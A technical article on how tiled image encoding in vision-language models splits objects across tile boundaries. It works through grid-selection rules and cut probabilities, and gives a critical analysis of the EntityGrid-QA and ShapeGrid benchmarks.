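# Objects split across tile boundaries in vision-language models that tile images

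## How image tiling works and when it cuts an object

A vision-language model uses two networks to answer questions about images. The vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns pixels into vectors, and a language model receives those vectors in one sequence with the words of the question. Each vector that reaches the language model is called a visual token and represents a small area of the image.

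Developers train most vision encoders on small square images, typically 224, 336 or 448 pixels on a side. At that size, a page of print or a distant road sign is illegible. When Liu, Li and colleagues wrote *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the openly available CLIP encoders went no higher than 336 by 336, and adapting one to larger inputs usually meant further training on a large set of image-text pairs. To capture more detail, they divided the image into pieces of the size the encoder already handled and encoded each piece separately, which is called tiled encoding. Papers call the pieces tiles, slices, crops, sub-images or patches, though "patches" also means the squares, about 14 pixels on a side, from which a vision transformer builds its input.

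The alternative to tiling is whole-image encoding, in which the encoder processes the full picture in one pass. According to *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026), most of the field has moved to this approach, although tiling matched or beat it in that paper's tests. Tiling is still common. *VTCBench* (2025) describes it in the open InternVL3.5 models and in GPT-5, whose image pipeline counts 140 tokens for each 512-pixel square.

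The drawback of tiling is that the grid sometimes places a tile boundary, the line where two tiles meet, across an object. No single tile then contains the whole object.

### One image from pixels to tokens

*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an image 800 pixels wide and 1,300 tall to explain the tiling scheme of InternVL 1.5, an open model whose scheme many later ones follow. A photograph of that size might show a shop sign near the middle, 100 pixels wide and 60 tall, running from x = 350 to x = 450.

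To select a grid, the model divides the picture's width by its height, gets 0.615, and finds the closest ratio among the 35 grids that one to twelve tiles can form. That ratio is 2:3, so the picture gets two columns and three rows. The model then resizes the picture to 896 by 1,344 pixels to fill that grid exactly with tiles 448 pixels on a side. The sign grows by 12% in width and 3% in height. Other models keep the proportions and fill the leftover area with blank pixels, a variant that *ID-Align* (2025) describes as common.

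Tiling then places a vertical boundary at x = 448 in the resized picture, which is x = 400 in the original and the middle of the sign. Each half of the sign is now 56 pixels wide, with one half at the right edge of a tile and the other at the left edge of the next tile.

The encoder processes the six tiles separately. It splits each tile into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 patches and passes them through layers of attention, the operation by which every patch draws information from every other. Patches can attend to each other within a tile but not across tiles (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*). Processing the tiles separately is partly a way to save computation. A single pass over the resized photograph would involve 6,144 patches and about 38 million patch pairs in every layer, compared with about 6 million pairs for six separate tiles.

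After encoding a tile, the model compresses the result into fewer visual tokens. InternVL 1.5 merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, which leaves 256 tokens per tile. A tile of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels wide and D-fold merging in each direction, yields HW/(D²P²) tokens. For InternVL 1.5, this is 448 × 448/(2² × 14²) = 256. Monkey and LLaVA-UHD, two other tiling models, compress with a resampler, a small attention module in which a fixed set of learned queries collects information from the patches. All three models compress each tile separately, so when a tile boundary splits a sign, each half is encoded and compressed before the model can combine it with information from the other half.

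The model also shrinks the entire picture to a 448 by 448 thumbnail and encodes it like a seventh tile. The sign is whole in the thumbnail but measures only 56 by 21 pixels, an area of about one and a half tokens, compared with roughly nine in the tiles. The language model therefore gets a sharp version of the sign split across two tiles, along with a blurred version that is whole. Liu and colleagues, who introduced tiling to the LLaVA models, added their own downsampled copy partly to supply global context and partly "to reduce the artifact of the split-encode-merge operation", so they knew from the start that splitting images caused problems.

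It is harder to say what happens without a thumbnail. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity screenshots whose tiled version used four tiles and no thumbnail. A preliminary probe had favoured tiling for two text fields, but the trained model still scored zero on both. The paper notes that no encoder pass covered the whole scene, so the evidence for any string crossing a tile boundary was split. It also cautions that tiling may not account for the whole drop in performance, because the projector (the layer that connects the encoder to the language model) may have been less well trained.

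The photograph's seven pieces take 256 tokens each, for a total of 1,792. The last step is to arrange these tokens in a sequence. InternVL 1.5 lists the tiles row by row, with each tile's tokens in reading order. Its successor, described in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), puts the thumbnail after the tiles. *Perception Encoder* (2025) puts the thumbnail first.

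### Where the two halves come together

Within a tile, two tokens that are side by side in the image are also adjacent in the sequence. Across the vertical tile boundary in the photograph, two side-by-side tokens are 241 places apart, because the rest of one tile and the beginning of the next lie between them. Liu and colleagues avoided this by putting the encoded tiles back together into one large feature map, removing the features that came only from padding, and then reading the map out row by row, with a marker token after each row. In that layout, the two edge tokens are adjacent in the sequence. But their contents are the same in either layout, because the encoder computed each token without access to the other tile.

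The two halves of the sign can first influence each other in the language model. Most of these language models are causal, meaning that each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the right half can use information from the left half but not the reverse. Every tile token can attend to a thumbnail placed before the tiles, and a thumbnail placed after them can attend to all the tiles. Tokens after the image, including those of the question and the answer, can attend to all of it.

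Tiling also loses information about position. Attention alone doesn't account for where a patch lies, so a vision transformer gives each patch a position code. In a tiled model, these codes restart in every tile. *TestHallVQA* (2026) describes this for encoders with rotary codes, which work by rotating the attention vectors. The codes apply within each sub-image and don't encode where the sub-images lie relative to one another. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* reports the same for learned codes, which are copied across all four tiles. The top left corner of every tile has the same code, and a shared encoder turns tiles with identical pixels into identical vectors. Monkey is a partial exception because it gives each tile its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights inside the shared encoder.

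The language model numbers its tokens, and many systems also mark rows or label tiles, so the layout is recoverable in principle. *TestHallVQA* questions whether this is enough. It cites a finding that visual vectors are typically ten to a thousand times longer than text vectors, and argues that they easily overwhelm position information added this late. This argument is based on vector lengths, not on measurements of what happens to a cut object.

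Every vision transformer, tiled or not, has milder boundaries because its encoder works on a grid of small squares. *ResVision* (2026) slid a 14-pixel pattern from the centre of one 32-pixel token to the centre of the next and compared the first token's features with their starting value. At the earliest stage measured, similarity fell from 1.00 to −0.06. At the third stage, in the output of the vision transformer, it fell only to 0.68, and averaging the two adjacent tokens raised it to 0.80. The loss was probably smaller there because attention had already spread information between neighbouring tokens, which the encoder cannot do across a tile boundary.

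### How models choose a grid

Whether the sign gets cut depends on the rule for choosing rows and columns, which varies a good deal between models. *Monkey* (Li, Yang and colleagues) slides a 448-pixel window over an image of preset size, 896 by 896 pixels in the main experiments and 1,344 by 896 at most. LLaVA-NeXT, which the open-source project LLaVA released in January 2024, uses a short list of grids under the name AnyRes. *LLaVA-UHD* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lets the tiles change shape to suit the image, to avoid both padding and distortion.

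| Model | Tile size in pixels | Grids | Rule | Most visual tokens, with thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 448 × 448 | 2 × 2; six tiles in some experiments | Input size fixed in advance | 1,280; 1,792 with six tiles |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 336 × 336 | 2 × 2, or a single row or column of 2, 3 or 4 | Keep the most detail without wasting pixels | 2,880 before padding removal |
| InternVL 1.5 | 448 × 448 | 35 grids of 1 to 12 tiles; up to 40 tiles in testing | Nearest aspect ratio, area only for ties | 3,328; 10,496 in testing |
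| LLaVA-UHD | Variable, near 336 × 336 in area | Up to 6 tiles | Tile shape closest to the encoder's | 448 |

LLaVA-NeXT's list of grids has no single-tile option, so the model cuts every image at least once, even a small one. Monkey's preset sizes have the same effect. In a 2 by 2 grid, the boundaries cross at the centre of the input, where the subject of a photograph is quite likely to be.

InternVL chooses a tile grid mainly by the image's aspect ratio, not its size. For an image of ratio r, the model picks the permitted grid of i columns and j rows that minimises |r − i/j|. Size matters only when several grids have the same ratio, such as 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, resized benchmark images from 224 to 2,048 pixels and found that InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70.2% of the questions. They tested models up to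 InternVL3.5, so the rule still applies to recent versions. The 800 by 1,300 photograph would still get six tiles if it were shrunk to 80 by 130, and the boundary would still pass through the middle of the sign.

Square images fit several grids equally well, so the choice depends on the image's size. The selection rule favours grids whose area is at most twice that of the original image. If the model uses the largest such grid, a square image of 633 pixels on each side stays whole. At 634 pixels it is split into a 2 by 2 grid, with boundaries through the centre, and at 951 pixels into a 3 by 3 grid, whose boundaries don't cross the centre.

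LLaVA-UHD's rule is finer and just as abrupt. Let the image measure W_I by H_I and the encoder's native input W_v by H_v. The model first computes how many tiles the image needs by area, rounded up:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{W_I \times H_I}{W_v \times H_v} \right\rceil$$

It then lists every way of arranging N − 1, N or N + 1 tiles in m columns and n rows. The neighbouring counts are there because a prime number such as 7 allows only a single strip. Each arrangement gets a score. Write a for the width of one tile divided by its height, which is (W_I/m)/(H_I/n), and b for the same ratio in the encoder's native input, W_v/H_v. Then the score is

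$$S = -\,|\log a - \log b|$$

The model uses the arrangement with the highest score. A score of zero means the tiles have exactly the encoder's shape. For a square encoder, the second logarithm is zero.

Suppose the encoder takes 336 by 336 pixels (112,896 in total) and the image is 830 by 680 (564,400 in total). The image has 4.9993 times the encoder's area, so N is 5 and the candidate grids have four, five or six tiles. A grid of two columns by two rows scores −0.199, and one of three columns by two rows scores −0.206. The model uses the 2 by 2 grid because its score is higher, which puts a vertical boundary at x = 415.

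Adding one column of pixels makes the image 831 by 680, which is 5.005 times the encoder's area. N becomes 6, so the candidate grids have five, six or seven tiles. The 2 by 2 grid would still have scored better than any of them, but it is excluded because it has four tiles. The selected grid has three columns and two rows, with vertical boundaries at x = 277 and x = 554.

A sign between x = 365 and x = 465 in the upper half of the picture is split across two tiles in the first case but fits entirely within the middle column in the second. Both grids have two rows, so the horizontal boundary at y = 340 cuts an object at the centre of the picture in either case.

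The extra pixel also changes the scale of the tiles and the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues scale each tile so that its patches fill the encoder's allowance of 576 as nearly as possible, then compress each tile to 64 tokens. This shrinks the sides of the first image's four large tiles by about 11% and enlarges those of the second image's six smaller tiles by about 9%. The token budget rises from 320 to 448. If a model read the sign correctly at 831 pixels but not at 830, the cause could be the absence of a boundary, the larger letters or the additional tokens.

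### How often a grid cuts an object

A little geometry gives the general risk. Suppose an object takes up a fraction f of the image's width and lies at a random position, every position inside the image being equally likely. Its left edge can then be anywhere from 0 to 1 − f. A boundary cuts the object if the left edge lies less than f to the left of it, so each boundary accounts for a stretch of length f. With K equal columns there are K − 1 boundaries. As long as the object is no wider than a column (f at most 1/K), the stretches do not overlap and all fit inside the available range. The chance of a vertical cut is therefore

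$$p = \frac{(K-1)\,f}{1-f}$$

At f = 1/K the formula correctly gives 1, because a randomly placed object as wide as a column almost never lines up exactly with one.

Rows work the same way. For an object that takes up the same fraction f of width and height in a K by K grid, the chance that at least one boundary cuts it is 1 − (1 − p)².

| Fraction of width and height | 2 × 2 grid | 3 × 3 grid | 4 × 4 grid |
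|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 40% | 56% |
| 0.20 | 44% | 75% | 94% |

So a finer grid cuts more objects. For an object a tenth of the image across, going from a 2 by 2 grid to a 4 by 4 grid raises the chance of a cut from about one in five to more than one in two. The chance of a cut in both directions, which spreads the object over four tiles, rises from 1% to 11%. The shop sign in the 800 by 1,300 photograph would have a 23% chance of crossing a boundary of its 2 by 3 grid if it were placed at random.

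The third column in the 831-pixel image avoids cutting an object in the middle of the width, but according to the formula, it doubles the risk of a vertical cut from 14% to 27% for a 100-pixel-wide object at a random position. Objects in real pictures are not spread evenly. Where they cluster near the middle, an odd number of columns will cut fewer objects than the formula predicts, and an even number will cut more.

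Not every cut is serious. When a single boundary cuts a randomly placed object, the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere across its width, so in one case out of five the smaller piece holds less than a tenth of that width. A dog is still recognisable without the tip of its tail, but a number that loses its last digit becomes a different number, and nothing in the tile with the remaining digits shows that one is missing.

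Adding tiles creates more cuts, but if the tiles have a fixed pixel size, it also enlarges the object. An object that spans a tenth of the picture's width is about 67 pixels wide in a 2 by 2 grid of 336-pixel tiles and about 134 in a 4 by 4 grid. When a benchmark score changes with the number of tiles, the change reflects the balance between the added detail and the added cuts.

### Cut objects and relations between tiles

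Tiling causes a second, similar-looking difficulty even when it cuts no object, because position codes are relative to each tile. Suppose the photograph shows a mug centred at x = 360 and a key at x = 440, with a tile boundary at x = 400 that neither object crosses. The encoder has everything it needs to recognise both. But the mug is nine tenths of the way across its tile and the key is one tenth of the way across the next, so the position codes place the mug further right than the key, even though it is further left in the picture. To answer which is further left, the language model has to combine each object's position within its tile with the tile's position in the picture.

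Neither tile may contain enough of the shop sign to identify it, so the language model has to work out what it is from features that the encoder computed on fragments. The mug and the key are each already identified, and the model only has to work out how they are related. Both tasks can be called cross-tile binding, but a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Overlapping tiles can put the entire sign in one tile if the overlap is at least as wide as the sign, but they do little for a mug and a key at opposite ends of the picture. Better information about the position of each tile should help the model relate the mug to the key, but it cannot supply letters that neither tile contains whole.

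Experiments on natural photographs tend to mix the effects of cutting objects with those of spreading whole objects across tiles. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) explains that it builds a synthetic test because slicing fragments the objects in natural images, making it difficult to separate spatial perception from understanding of content. *HiRes-LLaVA* (2024) isolates fragmentation by placing the same kinds of objects either on or away from the tile boundaries of a blank image. Counting requires a model both to recognise that two fragments are one object and to add up whole objects from several tiles, so a wrong total does not show which step failed.

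## The EntityGrid-QA test of objects on a tile boundary

EntityGrid-QA is a set of artificial images for testing whether a vision-language model does worse when a tile boundary cuts an object. *HiRes-LLaVA* introduced it in 2024 along with a model of the same name, which uses an adapter to pass information between tiles inside the vision encoder. Ordinary benchmarks also contain cut objects, but finding the questions that depend on them takes a lot of manual work, so the researchers placed objects at chosen positions on blank images.

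### How the test works

Each picture is a blank square twice as wide and twice as tall as the encoder's input. For an encoder that takes 224 by 224 pixels, the picture is 448 by 448 and divides into four tiles without resizing or padding. The researchers kept to this size because some of the models they compared, such as LLaVA-NeXT (LLaVA-1.6), could accept only four tiles.

The objects include printed words such as "apple", numbers such as 0.596, a teddy bear, simple shapes and traffic signs. They appear at nine positions in a three-by-three grid, numbered row by row from 1 at the top left to 9 at the bottom right. The tiles form a two-by-two grid, so the middle positions fall on tile boundaries. Objects at positions 2 and 8 straddle the vertical boundary, and those at 4 and 6 straddle the horizontal one. An object at position 5, where the boundaries cross, is spread over all four tiles.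 The corner positions, 1, 3, 7 and 9, each lie inside a single tile.

The multiple-choice questions cover three tasks: identification (what the object is), position (where one object lies relative to another), and counting (how many objects there are). A model's accuracy at a given position is its average accuracy over the three tasks.

To compare the two groups of positions, the researchers average accuracy over the five boundary positions and over the four corner positions, then express the loss as a share of the corner accuracy:

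$$G = \frac{A_{\text{corner}} - A_{\text{boundary}}}{A_{\text{corner}}}$$

LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.6624 in the corners and 0.5819 on the boundaries. The difference of 0.0805 is 12.2% of the corner score.

| Model | On a boundary | In a corner | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.582 | 0.662 | 12.2% |
| Monkey | 0.574 | 0.632 | 9.2% |
| XComposer | 0.592 | 0.680 | 12.9% |
| HiRes-LLaVA-224px | 0.620 | 0.665 | 6.8% |
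| HiRes-LLaVA-336px | 0.610 | 0.655 | 6.9% |

All five models did worse on the boundaries than in the corners. The gap was smallest for the two versions of HiRes-LLaVA, as one would expect if their adapter helps join the parts of a cut object. The 224-pixel version beat LLaVA-NeXT by 3.8 percentage points on the boundaries but by only 0.3 in the corners. Its gap was also smaller than XComposer's, but partly because it did 1.5 points worse in the corners. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the adapter's effect.

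It is also unclear how HiRes-LLaVA cut the pictures. Its slicing rule doubles the number of rows and columns whenever the resulting total is at most 16 tiles. Here, that would turn the 2 by 2 grid into a 4 by 4 grid. Assuming each corner object sits in the middle of its third of the picture, the extra boundaries would cut any that is wider than about a sixth of the picture. That would lower the corner scores and shrink the gap without any help from the adapter. *HiRes-LLaVA* describes every picture as divided into four, so the researchers may have switched the doubling off.

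### A misread number and a mismatched year

*HiRes-LLaVA* also gives examples from documents. In one, a boundary runs through the number 1.14 and Monkey reads it as 1.4.

In another example, a chart's years and percentages lie in different tiles, and LLaVA-NeXT gives the 2017 percentage for 2014. Here the boundary separates a label from its value, possibly without cutting through either.

HiRes-LLaVA answered both questions correctly. But the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and models sometimes drop a repeated digit or misread a chart even when no boundary is nearby. Showing Monkey the same chart with the boundary moved slightly left or right would have made it clearer whether the cut caused the error.

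### What the averages hide

The test averages three tasks that a cut could affect differently. LLaVA-NeXT's loss of 8 points might be 8 points in each task, or 24 points in counting and nothing in the other two. If all of the loss is in counting, the model may still recognise a cut teddy bear but count its halves as two bears. Some position and counting questions also involve several objects in different tiles.

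The published scores average position 5 with the other boundary positions, so they don't show whether cutting an object into four parts does more harm than cutting it into two. They do suggest that accuracy varied a good deal within both the boundary and corner groups. The results list a standard deviation of 0.0031 for LLaVA-NeXT. If this figure describes the nine positions, it must be a variance, because the gap between the two groups alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.040. Read as a variance, it means that the gap accounts for only about half of LLaVA-NeXT's variation across positions. For XComposer, the share is about three quarters.

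The pictures are also very simple, a limitation that *HiRes-LLaVA* acknowledges. A blank background makes the object easy to find in the thumbnail, where it is whole, so the test could understate the harm in a crowded photograph. On the other hand, a photograph offers clues that a blank background doesn't, such as a lead that makes half a dog easy to identify.

### Could the gap arise without tiles?

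A more basic problem is that the five boundary positions form a cross through the centre of the picture, while the comparison positions are its four corners. A model that does better with objects near the corners will show a gap between the two groups even if it never cuts the image into tiles. *HiRes-LLaVA* compared only tiled models, so its results can't rule out this explanation.

Models do have position biases of this kind. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, moved objects and arrows around an image and compared accuracy in the middle with accuracy in the surrounding area. All seven models did better away from the middle, including LLaVA-1.5, which encodes the whole image at 336 by 336 pixels, and Qwen2-VL, which also works without tiles. On naming an arrow's direction, Qwen2-VL scored 39.4% in the middle and 44.1%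 around it, a relative gap of 10.7%, which is larger than Monkey's gap on EntityGrid-QA.

LLaVA-1.5 had a gap of 14.9% on the same task, compared with 10.3% for LLaVA-NeXT, which uses tiles. These two gaps are weaker evidence because both models scored only a little above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions. InternVL, which also uses tiles, had a much larger gap of 28.7%. Tiling may have contributed, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell.

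*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a layout closer to that of EntityGrid-QA and reports different results. It arranged nine photographs in a 3 by 3 grid, 840 pixels on a side, and asked whether any of them matched a caption. For each of 10,000 captions, the matching photograph appeared in each of the nine places in turn. The study was about position bias, but its layout also tests the effect of cuts. By their usual rules, both LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3 divide a square image of this size into a 2 by 2 grid, so the boundaries run through the five photographs in the middle row and column and miss the four in the corners, as in EntityGrid-QA.

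The same relative gap is close to zero in these results. LLaVA-NeXT averaged 71.1% for photographs on the boundaries and 70.5% for those in the corners. It scored highest when the photograph was in the top middle, where a boundary cuts it in half.

| Test | Model | Uses tiles | Middle (%) | Corners or surroundings (%) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityGrid-QA | LLaVA-NeXT | Yes | 58.2 | 66.2 | 12.2% |
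| Arrow direction, Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | Yes | 17.9 | 20.0 | 10.3% |
| | InternVL | Yes | 21.6 | 30.3 | 28.7% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | No | 15.3 | 18.0 | 14.9% |
| | Qwen2-VL | No | 39.4 | 44.1 | 10.7% |
| Caption matching, Zhu and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | Yes | 71.1 | 70.5 | −0.8% |
| | InternVL3 | Yes | 83.0 | 85.2 | 2.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | No | 82.3 | 82.7 | 0.4% |
| | Qwen3-VL | No | 72.2 | 72.8 | 0.9% |

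InternVL3's gap is only about two percentage points larger than those of the two Qwen models, which don't use tiles. The task may be too easy to reveal much of the harm from splitting objects. Each photograph fills a ninth of the picture, and half a photograph of a beach is enough to match a caption about a beach. The correct answer is also always yes, so a model that tends to answer yes scores well even when it makes little use of the image.

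*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) used smaller objects, with a single coloured shape in each cell of a 9 by 9 grid, in pictures 672 pixels on a side. LLaVA-NeXT's boundaries fall at 336 pixels, the middle of the fifth row and the fifth column, so they should cut a centred shape in any of those 17 cells. If cuts did much harm, accuracy would drop along a cross through the middle. Instead, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT was worst at naming shapes in the top corners (83% and 90%) and scored 100% in almost every cell of the lower part, including cells on the vertical boundary. Its accuracy at judging whether a surface was matte or glossy was highest near the centre, at 81%, and fell to 45% towards the corners. These results show that LLaVA-NeXT has strong position biases that don't follow its tile boundaries. They don't show that cuts are harmless to text, because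 a star or a patch of gloss is probably easy to recognise from half of it or from the thumbnail.

These biases also vary widely between models that tile in the same way. In *HRScene*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) moved a photograph between the cells of a grid on a white background and asked models questions about it. On a 3 by 3 grid, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 scored 24.7 points higher in its best cell than on average, while the 40-billion-parameter version scored 4.6 points higher. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which has no tile boundaries, the difference was 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern of good and bad regions common to all the models.

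The EntityGrid-QA results give some reason to suspect that tile boundaries do harm, but it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the cuts. The results for Qwen2-VL show that position bias alone can produce a gap of that size, but LLaVA-NeXT's bias seems to change with the task. If HiRes-LLaVA's adapter repaired cuts completely, its remaining gap of about 7% would be a rough estimate of position bias, and a little under half of LLaVA-NeXT's 12% gap would be due to cutting. There is no evidence that the adapter does this, or that the two models have the same position bias.

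### Moving the grid instead of the object

A better control would keep the object in the same place and move the grid. Suppose a picture 784 pixels wide shows a teddy bear 80 pixels wide, centred at x = 336 on a blank background. Three columns of 224-pixel tiles cover 672 pixels, leaving 112 to spare, so the grid can start anywhere from x = 0 to x = 112 and leave out only blank background.

| First tile starts at | Boundaries at | The bear |
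|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | x = 224 and 448 | Whole, in the middle of a tile |
| x = 56 | x = 280 and 504 | Whole, 16 pixels from the edge of a tile |
| x = 112 | x = 336 and 560 | Cut in half |

The bear has the same size and position in the picture each time, and the model receives the same thumbnail and the same number of visual tokens. The shifts are multiples of 14 pixels, so an encoder with 14-pixel patches also divides the bear into patches the same way. If accuracy drops only when the grid cuts the bear, position bias can't be the reason.

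The version with the bear near the edge of a tile is there because the encoder may handle the margins of its input less well. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, found this weakness in CLIP, the family of encoders that the LLaVA models use. One large CLIP model correctly identified the objects in a photograph 94.2% of the time when the main object was near the centre and 76.7% of the time when it was not. In a tiled model, each tile is a separate input with its own centre and margins. A boundary object in EntityGrid-QA is both cut and at the margin of its tiles, while the corner objects are neither.

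This bias may not carry over to vision-language models. Chew and colleagues traced it mainly to the step in which CLIP condenses an image into a single vector. They found that the vectors for individual patches, which LLaVA models use, still contained information about the off-centre objects. Zhu and colleagues pasted photographs at different positions on a white background and found that the features reaching the language model matched the captions about equally well at each position. They attribute position bias to the language model's causal attention.

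For an open model, moving the grid requires only a change to the code that crops the tiles. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model. They could add a blank margin to one side of the picture to shift the boundaries, but that also changes where the object lies in the picture, and it may change the grid.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to use either method to compare objects or text on and off the tile boundaries of current models. In recent work on small objects, *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) divided large sheets into crops before giving them to models, and measured how well the models found symbols. GPT-5.6 found 77% of the symbols with one crop per image and 47% with eight crops packed into one image. This measures how searching more content at once affects detection, whereas a boundary test would compare symbols that the model's own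 grid cuts with symbols that it leaves whole.

Text would be a more sensitive test than teddy bears, since one wrong character makes the whole answer wrong. In a preliminary probe in *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, accuracy with tiling was 86% per character on eight-character codes, though the trained model did not bear out the probe's promising result. If errors are independent, the chance of reading a whole code correctly is 0.86 to the eighth power, or about 30%. If a boundary halved the accuracy of just one character, to 43%, that chance would also halve, to about 15%.

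## The ShapeGrid test of whole objects in different tiles

ShapeGrid is a set of artificial images that puts whole objects in different tiles, so a model only has to relate the contents of one tile to those of another. *LLaVA-UHD v3* introduced it to compare tiled encoding with whole-image encoding, and trained one model of each kind for the comparison. EntityGrid-QA had no untiled model to compare against.

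### Two models and one set of pictures

Both models use the SigLIP 2 vision encoder, the Qwen2-7B language model and the same type of projector. Both were trained on the same 4.3 million image-text pairs and then the same 858,000 instruction examples. Both accept images of up to about 1,008 by 1,008 pixels, so neither has a resolution advantage. One encodes the image in a single pass, while the other follows LLaVA-UHD's scheme and splits it into up to nine tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, plus a thumbnail.

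Each ShapeGrid picture consists of 336-pixel squares with one shape in each. The shapes come in nine kinds and seven colours, and their size and position within the square vary at random. The squares form one of five layouts: a pair side by side, a pair stacked, two by two, two by three, or three by two. LLaVA-UHD's rule always gives the grid that matches the layout a score of zero, the best possible, so each square becomes one tile.

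ShapeGrid uses about 4,000 pictures to test models on four tasks: comparing distances, comparing areas, judging where one shape lies relative to another, and counting. *LLaVA-UHD-v3 Pilot Experiment*, the page that accompanies the released test data, lists the scores for each task.

| Task | Whole-image encoding (%) | Tiled encoding (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | 60.4 | 51.3 | 9.1 |
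| Relative position | 73.5 | 64.7 | 8.8 |
| Relative area | 89.2 | 78.7 | 10.5 |
| Counting | 71.2 | 55.7 | 15.5 |
| Average | 73.6 | 62.6 | 11.0 |

No objects are cut in this test, so cutting can't explain the 11-point gap. Part of the gap may arise because the whole-image model is better overall, since it was also slightly ahead on general benchmarks. However, *LLaVA-UHD v4* later found the opposite on similar benchmarks.

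Lost information about the tiles' positions can't be the whole explanation either. That loss should hurt the position task most, but position has the smallest gap and counting the largest. Counting shapes or comparing their areas doesn't require knowing where each tile lies, because all the tiles have the same scale. The error rate on the area task still nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.3%.

The counting errors may occur because the thumbnail shows every shape a second time. A model that adds up the shapes in all its inputs would overcount. The researchers released both models' answers, so anyone could check whether the wrong totals tend to be too high.

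The result is also a little surprising because the tiled model receives a thumbnail, in which the encoder processes all the shapes together. Even in a picture of nine tiles, each square is 112 pixels wide in a 336-pixel thumbnail, which is plenty for a plain star. The thumbnail should therefore be enough for most of these questions. Either the model makes poor use of it or the tiles interfere with it. Testing the same model on the thumbnail alone would help to tell which.

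The two models were also trained differently. In the first stage, the tiled model received only thumbnails, while the whole-image model received pictures at their original resolution. The tiled model received tiles only in the second stage, which supplied about a sixth of all its training examples. This limited training on tiles could account for some of the 11 points, and that part might shrink with more training.

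ShapeGrid is easier than photographs in one way and harder in another. Each tile holds one whole shape, which makes recognition as easy as possible for a tiled encoder, and photographs rarely divide so cleanly. But almost every question requires the model to combine tiles, whereas many questions about a photograph concern a single spot. The test also has no pictures with two shapes inside one tile. If the tiled model did as well as the other model on such pictures and fell behind only when the same two shapes were equally far apart in different tiles, there would be much stronger evidence that the tile boundary causes the gap.

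### A cross-shaped pattern of errors

To study direction separately, the researchers made another 8,000 pictures in a three-by-three layout, called the Sudoku subset. A red pentagram occupies the centre square. The other eight squares contain shapes or everyday things such as a bear, a car or a plane, and the model must say in which direction one of them lies from the pentagram. *Do Multimodal Language Models Really Understand Direction?* (2024) reported that most models did no better than guessing on questions of this type.

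The whole-image model's accuracy was high and about equal in all eight directions. The tiled model lost accuracy directly above, below, left and right of the pentagram, but not diagonally from it. If the targets are evenly distributed, each direction has about 1,000 questions, and a difference of more than four or five percentage points between two directions is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cross probably comes from the tiling or from how the researchers trained the tiled model, because the whole-image model has the same components and training data but shows no cross. Position bias, a serious objection to EntityGrid-QA, is a less likely cause here. It could still matter, because the four side squares are closer to the middle than the corners are, and Fan and colleagues found that even models without tiles do worse near the middle.

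Distance in the image doesn't explain the cross. The four side tiles share an edge with the centre tile, while the corner tiles touch it only at a point, so the model does worst on the nearest tiles. Distance in the token sequence doesn't explain it either. If the tiles follow one another row by row, the left and right tiles are one place from the centre tile, the top and bottom tiles are three, and the corners are two or four.

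### What the attention map adds

The researchers also compared how strongly the answer's tokens attend to the image tokens in the correct square in the two models. In the tiled model, this attention was markedly weaker in the four side squares, while the corners were similar to one another. According to *LLaVA-UHD-v3 Pilot Experiment*, the root cause of the cross is that tiling disrupts attention.

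The match between the two patterns is suggestive, but the errors could be causing the low attention instead of resulting from it. A model that has chosen the wrong square will probably attend less to the correct one, so average attention would fall wherever errors are common. Separate attention maps for correct and incorrect answers would be an easy first check.

Attention can also fall without doing harm. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering a spatial question. Attention from the answer to the image fell by 35% to 46%, yet switching off the 5% of attention heads that most strongly linked the answer to the image changed no answers. The written reasoning already contained the information. In ShapeGrid, the direction could similarly reach the answer through the question's tokens.

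A causal test has to intervene in the model. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two methods that would suit ShapeGrid. The first blocks attention between chosen tokens and measures how much this harms performance on the task, but it doesn't show whether the model normally relies on that route. The second replaces the model's internal vectors for chosen tokens with those from a different picture. Replacing one square's vectors with those from a picture that has a different object in that square would show how much the square's own tokens contribute, and whether they contribute less on the sides than at the corners.

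### Where the layout could get lost

Research on other models suggests that the vision encoder is a likelier weak point than attention in the language model. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families and found that information about the order of objects comes mainly from the vision encoder. They trained simple classifiers to read an object's place in the order from that object's tokens. The classifiers also worked on background tokens, so the encoder had spread the layout well beyond the objects. The experiment didn't test tiling, but a tiled encoder can't spread information from one tile to another and can encode the whole layout only from the thumbnail.

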